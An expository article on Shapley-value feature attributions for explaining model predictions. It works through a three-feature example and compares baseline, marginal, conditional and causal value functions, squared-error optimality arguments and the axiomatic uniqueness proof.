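# Shapley values for explaining model predictions, and the squared-error arguments for them

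## The attribution problem and the Shapley formula

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the parties who jointly produced it. It comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve by acting together. Machine learning researchers use it to explain the predictions of a model, which is any function that turns the values of its input features into a number, such as a probability or a price. A feature is one input variable, such as a passenger's sex or the floor area of a house. The features are the parties, and the Shapley value gives each one a score. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and some reference output.

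People want such scores because the models that predict best are often the hardest to interpret. A deep neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees performs so many operations on its inputs that a reader can learn almost nothing from its parameters about why one prediction was high and another low. Defenders of the Shapley value cite a short list of axioms that no other rule satisfies, and results in which the scores minimise a squared error.

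### What an attribution answers

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature, that divides the credit for a single prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?"

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give an example from the passenger list of the Titanic. The overall chance of survival was 32 per cent. For one adult woman travelling third class, a simple probabilistic model estimated hers at 67 per cent. Her sex was the only feature that raised the estimate; her class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. A neural network gave her a worse chance because third class weighed much more heavily against her in that model. The explanations differ because the models differ, and neither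 explains why she survived. Sarpong and Commey point out that an attribution becomes a statement about causes in the world only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that users rarely state those assumptions.

The Titanic scores are local attributions, which concern one case, while global attributions describe a model's behaviour as a whole. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. A feature's coefficient is a reasonable global score, and the coefficient times the feature's value in a given case is a reasonable local one. The local score implicitly compares the feature's value with zero. Every local attribution involves some comparison of this kind, because it divides up the difference between this prediction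 and another output, and that difference depends on the reference point chosen.

With a linear model the division is easy, since moving a feature from its reference value to its actual value changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are doing. The trouble starts when features interact. Take a model with three features,

f = 6·x1 + 3·x2 + 12·x1·x2·x3,

and explain its prediction at (1, 1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0, 0). The prediction is 21 and the baseline output is 0, so there are 21 units to divide. Six of them plainly belong to feature 1 and three to feature 2. The remaining 12 appear only when all three features equal 1, and it is not obvious who should get them.

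One could reset each feature to zero in turn and record the drop in output, which is 18 for feature 1, 15 for feature 2 and 12 for feature 3. These drops sum to 45, more than twice the total to be attributed, because each one includes the whole interaction. One could instead start from the baseline and switch on each feature alone, which raises the output by 6, 3 and 0. These increases sum to only 9 because none of them includes the interaction, and feature 3 appears to contribute nothing.

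Testing features one at a time can also fail by giving no credit to any of them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the example of (1 OR 1), an expression that is true if either part is true. Hiding either value alone leaves the answer at 1, so a method that hides one value at a time scores both at zero. They observed that existing general-purpose explanation methods had this flaw, and they remedied it by looking at every subset of the features.

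### Coalitions, value functions and marginal contributions

N denotes the set of all features, and n denotes their number. A coalition is a subset S of N, whose members count as present and the other features as absent. The value function v assigns to each coalition S the model's output when only the features in S are present. A set of features and a value function together form a game in the game-theoretic sense.

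A model does not come with a value function. As Chen and colleagues stress, a model accepts a full list of inputs and a game accepts a set of players, so the analyst has to decide what stands in for an absent feature, and the scores depend on that decision. In the running example the stand-in is the baseline value, zero. That gives eight coalition values, each of which takes one run of the model:

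| Coalition S | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 6 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 9 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 6 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 21 |

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in output when i joins. Feature 3 adds nothing to the empty coalition, to {1} or to {2}, and adds 12 to {1, 2}. Feature 1 adds 6 to every coalition except {2, 3}, to which it adds 18. Feature 2 adds 3 to every coalition except {1, 3}, to which it adds 15. Each feature therefore has four marginal contributions, and an attribution has to reduce them to one number.

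### The formula and its factorials

The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of its marginal contributions:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. An exclamation mark denotes a factorial, the number of ways to arrange that many items in a row: 3! = 3·2·1 = 6, and 0! = 1 by convention.

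If the features join one at a time, with all n! orders equally likely, the weight on a coalition S is the probability that exactly the members of S join before feature i. The members of S can come before i in |S|! different orders, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 features can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the probability is |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore its average marginal contribution over all orders.

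Individual coalitions get the most weight when they are very small or very large. In a random ordering, feature i is equally likely to take any of the n positions, so each possible size of S receives a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With ten features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while each of the 126 coalitions made of four of the other nine features has a weight of 1/1260.

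In the running example n is 3. The empty coalition gets a weight of 2/6, each single feature 1/6, and the pair of the other two features 2/6. For feature 1 the sum is (2/6)·6 + (1/6)·6 + (1/6)·6 + (2/6)·18 = 2 + 1 + 1 + 6 = 10. Listing the six orders gives the same answer without any weights:

| Order of joining | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 21 |
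| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 21 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 21 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| Sum | 60 | 42 | 24 | 126 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 |

Every row totals 21 because each order starts with the empty coalition and ends with the full one, so its steps add up to the difference in value between the two. The averages therefore also total 21. For any game, the scores sum to v(N) − v(empty set), a property game theorists call efficiency.

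The table also shows that the feature that joins last gets all of the disputed 12 units. Each feature is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of them on average, and the scores are 6 + 4, 3 + 4 and 0 + 4. Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the Shapley value by dividing up interactions instead of starting from random orders. They define a coalition's interaction as its value minus the interactions of all its smaller subsets. Here the interactions are 6 for {1}, 3 for {2}, 12 for {1, 2, 3} and zero for the rest. Each feature takes an equal share of every interaction it belongs to, and they prove that the resulting scores are always the Shapley values. They justify equal shares by noting that an interaction would vanish if any one of its members were missing. This is true of all three features in the example, but someone who thinks feature 3 only amplifies the other two may still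 think 4 units is too many for it.

The same method fixes the (1 OR 1) case. When both values are hidden and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected answer is 3/4. Revealing either value, or both, raises it to 1. Each value therefore has an interaction of 1/4 by itself, and the pair has an interaction of −1/4 because revealing the second value adds nothing. Splitting the pair's interaction equally gives each value a score of 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, and the two scores sum to 1/4, the total increase from 3/4 to 1.

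Exact calculation requires a value for every subset of features, which means eight values for three features and 1,048,576 for twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about twenty features, unless the model has a structure, such as that of a decision tree, that permits a shortcut.

### History

Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953, in a paper on games with any number of players. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as an evaluation of a player's prospects before play. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defined it by having players arrive in random order, and applied it to small economic models. In one model, a landlord owns a cornfield and the other players are landless peasants. Peasants who arrive before the landlord produce nothing. When the landlord arrives, he adds the entire harvest that the peasants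 already present can bring in. His value is the average of that harvest over all his possible positions in the order.

In Shapley's setting, v(S) was the amount a coalition S could be sure of winning whatever the other players did, and he assumed that players could transfer their winnings freely among themselves. Statistics uses the same formula, but a model's features don't win anything or bargain with each other, so any argument for the scores has to work without assuming that players agree on a division.

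The move began with regression, which fits an equation to predict an outcome from several variables. When the predictors are strongly correlated, their fitted coefficients become unreliable, and a useful predictor can even appear to contribute negatively to the fit. *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001) used the Shapley value to compare predictors in this situation. Other statisticians had published the same averaging method at least ten years earlier without recognising it as Shapley's. The total to be divided was the coefficient of multiple determination, the share of the outcome's variation that the whole regression accounts for. The scores were global because this share is calculated for a model over a whole dataset.

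Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions. In their first version, they retrained the classifier on every subset of features. In their 2010 paper, they instead kept one trained model, averaged its output over possible values of the absent features, and estimated the scores from randomly drawn feature orders. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, presented a method that works for any classification or regression model and again varies all subsets of the inputs.

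SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) came out of this line of work. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) described their proposal as an extension of the Slovenian pair's method. They also remarked that a Shapley value is a mean, and that a mean is the best single guess under squared error, so a suitable regression might recover the Shapley values. They developed the proposal in full in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). There they observed that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction by an additive approximation, a function that gives each coalition the sum of its members' scores plus a constant. The six include LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex one around a single case, and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through a neural network. They argued that,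 within this class, only the Shapley values satisfy a small set of desirable properties. Chen and colleagues (2022) compared 24 distinct algorithms for computing Shapley explanations.

### Three meanings of "error"

The literature on these scores uses the word "error", and often a squared error, for quantities that have little to do with one another.

The most familiar error is the model's error in predicting the data. Suppose the true outcome in the running example is 15. The model predicted 21, missing by 6. The Shapley values are still 10, 7 and 4, because they divide the prediction and do not use the true outcome. Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested this by deliberately letting a neural network overfit a dataset that contained no pattern. The network was right half the time, no better than always naming the more common class, and the explanations showed the spurious rules it had learned. An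 analyst can also build the game on the model's loss, a numerical penalty for wrong predictions, which Chen and colleagues list among the options. This is a different game, in which the scores divide the model's error among the features instead of its prediction.

Attribution error is the gap between a score and the marginal contribution it stands for, or between a sum of scores and the output it stands for. Feature 3 has a score of 4, but its marginal contribution is 0 in four of the six orders and 12 in the other two. The scores of features 1 and 2 sum to 17, but the model's output with only those two present is 9. The sum has to agree with the model only for the empty and the full coalition. More computation can't remove these gaps, because they come from using one number per feature to describe a model in which features interact. Lundberg and Lee's squared loss between a model and its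 explanation measures a gap of this sort, although it looks much like the loss that engineers minimise when they train the model.

Estimation error is the gap between a computed Shapley value and the exact one. It arises when we average over a sample of orders instead of all of them. If we draw two orders at random for the running example, the estimate for feature 3 will be 0, 6 or 12, depending on how often it comes last, so it cannot equal the exact value of 4. More draws bring the estimate closer to 4 but don't change the attribution error of the exact score.

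A small error of one kind doesn't imply that the others are small. Without the product term, the model in the example is linear, so each feature adds the same amount in every order. The attribution error is then zero and a single order gives the exact scores, however badly the model predicts. Štrumbelj and Kononenko saw something similar in their experiments, where they needed the fewest samples to estimate scores for the models that had learned almost nothing. One such classifier had an accuracy of 0.32 on data where always predicting the most common class would have scored 0.33.

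## What it means for a feature to be absent

The scores of 10, 7 and 4 in the running example depend on replacing absent features with zero. Other replacements give different scores for the same model and prediction, and researchers have argued since 2019 about which replacement is right.

### Three value functions

Let x be the input we want to explain, x_S its values on the features in S, and R the set of the other features. Let X be a randomly chosen case from the data.

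The simplest rule takes the absent features from one fixed reference input x′, the baseline:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R).

The scores then explain why the model treated this case differently from the baseline case, which an analyst can choose to suit the user. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a refused loan. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets a score of zero. If the analyst does the same for every unchangeable feature, the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. They concede that choosing a baseline takes effort and that sometimes no single baseline is compelling.

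The marginal value function averages over many reference inputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where E denotes an average over the data. We fix the features in S at their actual values and copy the rest from a random case, whether or not the two parts fit together. The result is what the model would output on average if someone set these inputs by hand and left the others to vary as they usually do. Many authors therefore call it the interventional value function. Its Shapley values equal the baseline scores averaged over baselines from the data.

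The conditional value function averages only over the cases that agree with x on every feature in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The conditional value function, also called the observational value function, is the output someone should expect if they know x_S and nothing else about the case. If the features are independent, x_S gives no information about the others, so the marginal and conditional versions are equal.

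They differ when features depend on each other. Suppose that in the running example's data, features 1 and 2 are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and feature 3 always equals feature 1. The model is still f = 6·x1 + 3·x2 + 12·x1·x2·x3, and the input is still (1, 1, 1).

| Coalition S | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| {1} | 6 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
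| {2} | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| {3} | 0 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| {1, 2} | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| {1, 3} | 6 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Shapley values | 10, 7, 4 | 5.5, 5.5, 2.5 | 3.5, 6.5, 3.5 |

The marginal scores and the conditional scores each add up to 13.5, because the average output is 7.5 and not 0. Feature 1 ranks first under the baseline version, ties with feature 2 under the marginal version, and ranks below feature 2 under the conditional version, which splits feature 1's credit between it and its copy.

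A further variant makes the absent features independent of one another as well, by copying each from a different random case. Sundararajan and Najmi show with a small example that this differs from the marginal version. If f = x1·x2 and the features are two fair coins that always match, the average output is 1/2 over the real data but 1/4 when the coins are drawn independently. At (1, 1), the total to divide is therefore 1/2 in the marginal version and 3/4 in this variant.

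### Two identical coins

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the disagreement with a simple example. X1 and X2 are fair coins with values 0 and 1, and they always land the same way. The model is f = x1, so it ignores the second coin. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

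Under the conditional version, v(empty set) = 0.5, and v({1}) and v({1, 2}) are both 1. The value v({2}) is also 1, because a 1 on the second coin guarantees a 1 on the first. Whichever coin joins first adds 0.5 and whichever joins second adds nothing, so each coin scores 0.25.

Under the marginal version, fixing the second input at 1 leaves the first free to vary, so v({2}) stays at 0.5. The first input adds 0.5 in both orders and the second adds 0 in both, so their scores are 0.5 and 0.

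The fixed baseline (0, 0) gives 1 and 0, and the baseline (1, 1) gives 0 and 0. These are the only two cases in the data, so the marginal answer is the average of the two results.

The marginal scores reflect the fact that the first model does not use X2, but they also depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. A second model, f = x1 + 10·(x1 − x2), shows this. In every case that can occur, x1 − x2 is zero, so the two models give the same output. The conditional scores are again 0.25 and 0.25, but the marginal scores are now 5.5 and −5, because they depend on the model's outputs at the impossible inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Most of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether this is a defect.

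### The best prediction from partial information

The conditional expectation has the smallest expected squared error of all ways of predicting f(X) from the known features X_S.

The proof is short. Write m_S for E[f(X) | X_S], and let g be any other prediction that uses only X_S. Since f − g = (f − m_S) + (m_S − g),

E[(f − g)²] = E[(f − m_S)²] + 2·E[(f − m_S)(m_S − g)] + E[(m_S − g)²].

Among cases that share the same values of X_S, m_S − g is constant, and f − m_S averages to zero because m_S is the average of f over those cases. The middle term is therefore zero. The first term does not involve g, and the last term reaches its minimum of zero when g = m_S. The only assumption is that f(X) has a finite variance.

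In the coin example, the conditional version predicts the output from X2 with no error, while the marginal version always predicts 0.5 and has an expected squared error of 0.25.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) turned this property into a method by training a second network to predict the model's output from inputs with some features masked, using squared error as the loss. On a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, the network's error was 0.0441, compared with 0.0634 for the marginal method and 0.0436 for the best possible prediction. On measurements of abalone, a shellfish, the network's error was 0.0200 and the marginal method's was 0.0647. The error can't reach zero because the unmasked features don't fully determine the output.

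v is optimal for each coalition separately. The proof doesn't use the Shapley average, which isn't optimal in this sense. For example, the best prediction from X2 = 1 is 1, while the average output plus the score of X2 is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An analyst who gave all the credit to whichever feature comes first in the alphabet would be dividing up the same optimal predictions. Frye and colleagues sample coalitions with the Shapley weights when they train their network. But if the network is flexible enough to fit each coalition separately, the best output for each is the conditional expectation, whatever positive weights they use.

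Squared error by itself also does not favour the data distribution over any other. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, for any baseline, some distribution makes the conditional scores arbitrarily close to the baseline scores. For example, each feature can independently take its baseline value almost always and its actual value very rarely. Whichever features are known, the others are then almost certainly at the baseline. Likewise, the marginal version is the best prediction of the model's output when inputs are spliced, with X_S from one case and the other features from another. The squared-error proof therefore supports the conditional version only if the aim is to predict the model's output on cases like those in the data.

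### Dividing variance and loss over a whole dataset

The same identity leads to a global score. If we let g be the constant E[f(X)], it becomes

Var f(X) = E[(f − m_S)²] + Var(m_S).

Knowing X_S therefore reduces the smallest achievable squared error by Var(m_S), the variance of m_S. Taking v(S) = Var(m_S) as the value function gives Shapley values that divide the variance of the model's output among the features. Owen proposed this in 2014, and his 2017 paper with Prieur, *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, examined the case where features depend on each other. Computing these values requires neither the true outcomes nor retraining the model.

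In the running example, with feature 3 still a copy of feature 1, the output has a variance of 65.25. Feature 1 alone explains 36 of that, and feature 2 alone explains 20.25. Yet the Shapley values of features 1, 2 and 3 are 19.5, 26.25 and 19.5, so feature 2 ranks first. Anyone who used these values to rank features by how informative each is alone would get the order wrong.

A feature can move the output a great deal without making it any more accurate. For accuracy the value function needs the true outcome Y, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, supply one. Their method, SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), sets v(S) to the reduction in expected loss when the model goes from its average prediction to the prediction m_S:

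v(S) = E[loss(E[f(X)], Y)] − E[loss(m_S, Y)].

With squared loss, v(S) equals 2·Cov(Y, m_S) − Var(m_S), where Cov is the covariance. For the best possible model, the covariance equals the variance of m_S, so SAGE and Owen's scores divide the same quantity. For a model that has learned only noise, the covariance is zero on fresh data, so v(S) is negative. Variance attribution would still give positive scores to the features that such a model relies on.

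If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, and the model is again the best possible one, v(S) is the mutual information between Y and X_S, which is how much learning X_S reduces uncertainty about Y. Covert and colleagues also point out that the scores don't change if we replace a feature with an invertible function of it, such as a gene count with its logarithm, and that two features which determine each other always get equal scores. If we instead scored each of those two features by removing it alone and retraining, both would look useless, as in the (1 OR 1) case.

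All of this depends on conditional expectations. In practice, Covert and colleagues fill in the absent features from the marginal distribution because it is easier, and they acknowledge that the scores then reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less. This substitution can change the scores a lot. Frye and colleagues took a network that classified abalone as young or old from eight tightly correlated body measurements, and divided its accuracy among those measurements. The conditional scores were positive, but one of the marginal scores was large and negative, which suggested that the measurement harmed the model even though the model used it well.

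*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) raises the opposite complaint about SAGE. A feature that the model never uses can score highly because it is correlated with one that matters. Most features then get some importance, and the list is too long to be useful. The same problem arose in the coin example, and it comes from the conditional expectation, regardless of which total we divide.

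### Where the two camps disagree

The argument began because SHAP's definition and its software used different expectations. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with the conditional expectation, which is hard to compute, so they approximated it with the marginal expectation by assuming that features are roughly independent.

Aas, Jullum and Løland accepted the definition but tried to improve the approximation. In a 2019 paper subtitled *More accurate approximations to Shapley values*, they sampled the absent features from estimated conditional distributions instead. Janzing and colleagues replied in the same year that the approximation was itself the right definition.

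Defenders of the marginal expectation start from the premise that the thing to explain is the model itself. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers typed into the algorithm. The real features may cause each other in complicated ways, but the numbers cause only the output. Setting some of the numbers and leaving the rest alone therefore gives exactly the marginal expectation, and an analyst needs no knowledge of causes in the outside world. Anyone who accepts this premise will also accept that an input the algorithm ignores should score zero. Sundararajan and Najmi analysed diabetes data in which a linear model ignored seven of the ten features, and the conditional method gave those seven nonzero scores.

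This result is consistent with Shapley's theorem, as both papers say. The null-player axiom, which gives zero to a player who never adds anything, holds for the game v, and the second coin does add something in the conditional game. Both papers call for the axiom to hold for the model f, which is an additional requirement.

Conditional scores for the sum of two models, f1 + f2, equal the scores for f1 plus those for f2, as long as all three games include both features. Sundararajan and Najmi also report a failure of this additivity, but they get it by scoring f1 = y² as if y were the only feature and f2 = x as if x were the only feature. With both features in every game, y gets 11.25 for f1, 2 for f2 and 13.25 for the sum in their example.

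Their calculation does show that conditional scores depend on which features are on the list. The first coin scores 0.25 when the second is on the list and 0.5 when it isn't. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health data on 25,535 Americans. They predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, but not to the model, it took on some importance and the scores of the other features shrank. I think this is a bigger problem for the conditional approach than the nonzero score itself, because an analyst can reduce a feature's score by adding columns that resemble it.

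Supporters of conditional scores argue that a model's output on impossible inputs is worthless as evidence, because training only shapes the model's behaviour on inputs like the training data. Frye and colleagues describe realistic inputs as lying on a "data manifold", a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. The spliced inputs used for marginal scores usually fall off this surface. As with the second coin model above, many formulas can agree on the manifold and differ greatly elsewhere, but they all have the same conditional scores.

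One test of this used artificial data with 20 features. In 99 per cent of cases, all the features follow one hidden switch. In the other 1 per cent, the first five follow the opposite setting, and a model learned to identify these outliers with perfect accuracy. An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if it gave the five highest scores to the first five features. The marginal method failed for a quarter of outliers when there was hardly any noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional method failed far less often. The marginal method did worse because it splices cases together, and splicing two normal cases with opposite switch settings creates an artificial outlier.

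A third argument is that only the conditional version agrees with the standard axioms of probability. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) make this argument in *Explaining by Removing*, which compares 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. In the coin example, the marginal version predicts an output of 0.5 when only X2 = 1 is known. But X1 is then certain to be 1, so learning it is certain to raise the prediction to 1. Nobody should hold an expectation that they are certain to revise upwards. This is a good argument if v(S) is meant to be an expectation about a case that someone partly knows, but it doesn't apply if v(S) is the result of setting inputs by hand.

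The experiments are weaker evidence than they appear. Janzing and colleagues ran simulations with linear models and defined the true contribution of feature j as its coefficient times the distance of x_j from its average. The marginal scores came very close to this value and the conditional ones did not. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal scores could differ from it only through sampling noise. The outlier test has a milder version of the same problem, because its correct answers are defined by how the data were generated rather than by how the model computes its output.

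Both camps appeal to fairness. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who sees a large conditional score for a protected attribute may conclude that the model is sensitive to it when it isn't. Frye and colleagues worry that an auditor who relies on marginal scores may miss a real problem. They trained a network on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on any change in output when the sex entry changes. The new network agreed with the old one on over 98.5 per cent of cases and was just as accurate. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional scores.

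I think both scores are accurate here. Changing the entry for sex wouldn't change the second network's output, but that output still varies with sex because other features carry the same information. The first fact is relevant to a rule against using sex as an input, and the second to a rule against results that track sex. A nonzero conditional score can't show that anything improper happened, because a feature gets one whenever it is correlated with a legitimate predictor.

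### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Chen and colleagues describe marginal scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data, and they propose choosing between them according to the application.

Their first example is a bank that refuses loans. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities, on records from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time, while tracking the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They acknowledge that this makes sense for a linear model, where the marginal ranking starts with the change that moves the output most. Resetting a correlated feature that the model ignores doesn't change the output. The experiment shows how to lower the predicted risk, but applicants may not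 be able to make those changes, and the changes may not make them more likely to repay.

The second application is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. The measurements of 1,000 genes were real, but the response was simulated as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so the relevant genes were known. The model was a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal scores give zero to every gene the model doesn't use, which would be a drawback for a biologist who wants candidates for further tests.

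However, marginal scores did about as well as conditional ones when an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, replaced the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. So it may be better to get information about the data by choosing a suitable model than by choosing a value function. Neither method can identify which of two perfectly correlated genes is the cause, so when both score 0.25, it could be either.

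Chen and colleagues think most users of explanation methods want to understand the model itself, and should therefore use the marginal version. That seems right to me for debugging, or for asking what a particular input does. The objection about impossible inputs still applies, and Chen and colleagues hoped researchers would find ways to rewrite models in terms of independent features, where the two versions agree. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy, and reports both versions in its experiments on income data. Sarpong and Commey think the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation, and want authors to state which one they used.

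### Causal value functions

Neither version shows what would happen if we changed a feature in the world. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate this with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose only education is present. The marginal version draws age and seniority without regard to education, as if education had no effect on seniority. The conditional version draws them from people with the same education, so age changes along with seniority, even though getting a degree doesn't change a person's age.

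A do-Shapley value uses a third kind of average,

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)],

where "do" is the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl for setting a variable from outside. Y can be a real outcome or the output of a model. Everything downstream of the change responds to it and everything upstream stays as it was. With education set this way, seniority changes and age does not. Janzing and colleagues used the same notation for the marginal version, but they were setting the numbers that go into the algorithm, which have no effect on one another.

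The scores now depend on the causal relations between features, which the data may not be enough to determine. In the two-coin example with f = x1, if the second coin copies the first, setting the second has no effect on the first, so v({2}) is 0.5 and the scores are 0.5 and 0. If the first coin copies the second, setting the second to 1 makes the first 1 as well, and the scores are 0.25 and 0.25. If a hidden cause drives both, the scores are again 0.5 and 0. The model and the observed data are identical in all three cases. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports the same pattern for a related method, whose scores equal the marginal ones when two features share a hidden cause and the conditional ones when each feature affects the other.

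Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional expectation but average only over orderings that add causes before their effects. This gives more of the credit to features near the start of a causal chain.

Do-Shapley values need a diagram of which variables affect which, and the diagram and the data together must determine each v(S). Every combination of values must also have positive probability, which rules out exact copies like the coins. Until recently, each coalition needed its own formula and its own fitted models. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single causal model of all the variables and use it to simulate every intervention. In 30 repetitions on artificial data, their more flexible models recovered the true do-Shapley values well, and a simple linear one did worse. Marginal scores were far from the true values, as expected, since they measure something else.

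They list the need for a known diagram as their first limitation, since a wrong diagram gives wrong scores. Algorithms can suggest a diagram from data, and experts can correct it. A later paper, *cc-Shapley* (2026), argues in its subtitle that measuring feature importance "needs causal context". A user who has only a trained model and a table of data usually lacks that context.

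## The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

A value function assigns a value to each of the 2^n coalitions, and many rules could reduce these values to n scores. The usual defence of the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. This defence applies equally to the baseline, marginal and conditional versions, because the axioms concern the game, not the model behind it.

### The four axioms

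A rule φ takes any game v on the feature set N and returns a score φ_i(v) for each feature i. The axioms are:

- Efficiency: the scores φ_i(v) add up to v(N) − v(empty set).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φ_i(v) = φ_j(v).
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φ_i(v) = 0.
- Linearity: φ_i(a·v + b·w) = a·φ_i(v) + b·φ_i(w) for any games v and w and any numbers a and b.

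The game a·v + b·w gives each coalition S the value a·v(S) + b·w(S). When a and b are both 1, the condition is called additivity, and the proof below uses only this case.

The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. The table of orders in the first section shows why efficiency holds. If features i and j are interchangeable, swapping their places in an order produces another order in which j adds what i added before, so their averages are equal. A null player adds nothing in any order, so its average is zero. Linearity holds because each marginal contribution is a difference of two values of the game. It is harder to prove that no other rule satisfies all four.

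### The proof by unanimity games

For a nonempty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T assigns the value 1 to every coalition that includes all of T and 0 to every other coalition.

The first three axioms fix the scores for any multiple c·u_T. A feature outside T never changes the value, so it is a null player and gets 0. A coalition missing any member of T has value 0, so any two members of T are interchangeable and get the same score. By efficiency, the scores add up to c, so each member of T gets c/|T|.

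Every game is a sum of such games plus a constant. The coefficients are the interactions that Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided equally, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends after the economist John Harsanyi. In symbols, the dividend of T is

d_T = v(T) − v(empty set) − (the sum of d_R over all smaller nonempty coalitions R inside T).

By construction, v(S) equals v(empty set) plus the dividends of all nonempty coalitions inside S. Every feature is a null player in the constant game v(empty set), so this constant adds nothing to any score.

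By additivity, the score of feature i in v is the sum of its scores in the separate pieces:

φ_i(v) = Σ d_T / |T|, over all coalitions T that contain i.

The axioms determine the result of every step, so at most one rule can satisfy them. The Shapley value satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does.

In the running example, the model's three terms are already multiples of unanimity games. With a baseline of zero, the product x1·x2·x3 equals 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise.

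| Term | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6·x1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3·x2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 12·x1·x2·x3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The dividends are less obvious for the marginal value function from the previous section, where feature 3 is a copy of feature 1. The empty coalition has value 7.5, and the dividends are 3 for {1}, 4.5 for {2}, 3 for {1, 3}, 3 for {1, 2, 3} and zero for the rest. Splitting each dividend equally among the members of its coalition gives feature 1 a total of 3 + 1.5 + 1 = 5.5, feature 2 a total of 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 and feature 3 a total of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, as before.

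The theorem concerns rules that score every possible game, and the axioms restrict the scores of a single game very little. The running example has no null player and no two interchangeable features, so efficiency is the only axiom that restricts its scores directly. Taken alone, the example could be scored 21, 0 and 0 without violating any axiom. The proof arrives at 10, 7 and 4 because the same rule must also score 6·x1, 3·x2 and 12·x1·x2·x3 as separate models, and each feature's scores in those models must add up to its score in the full model.

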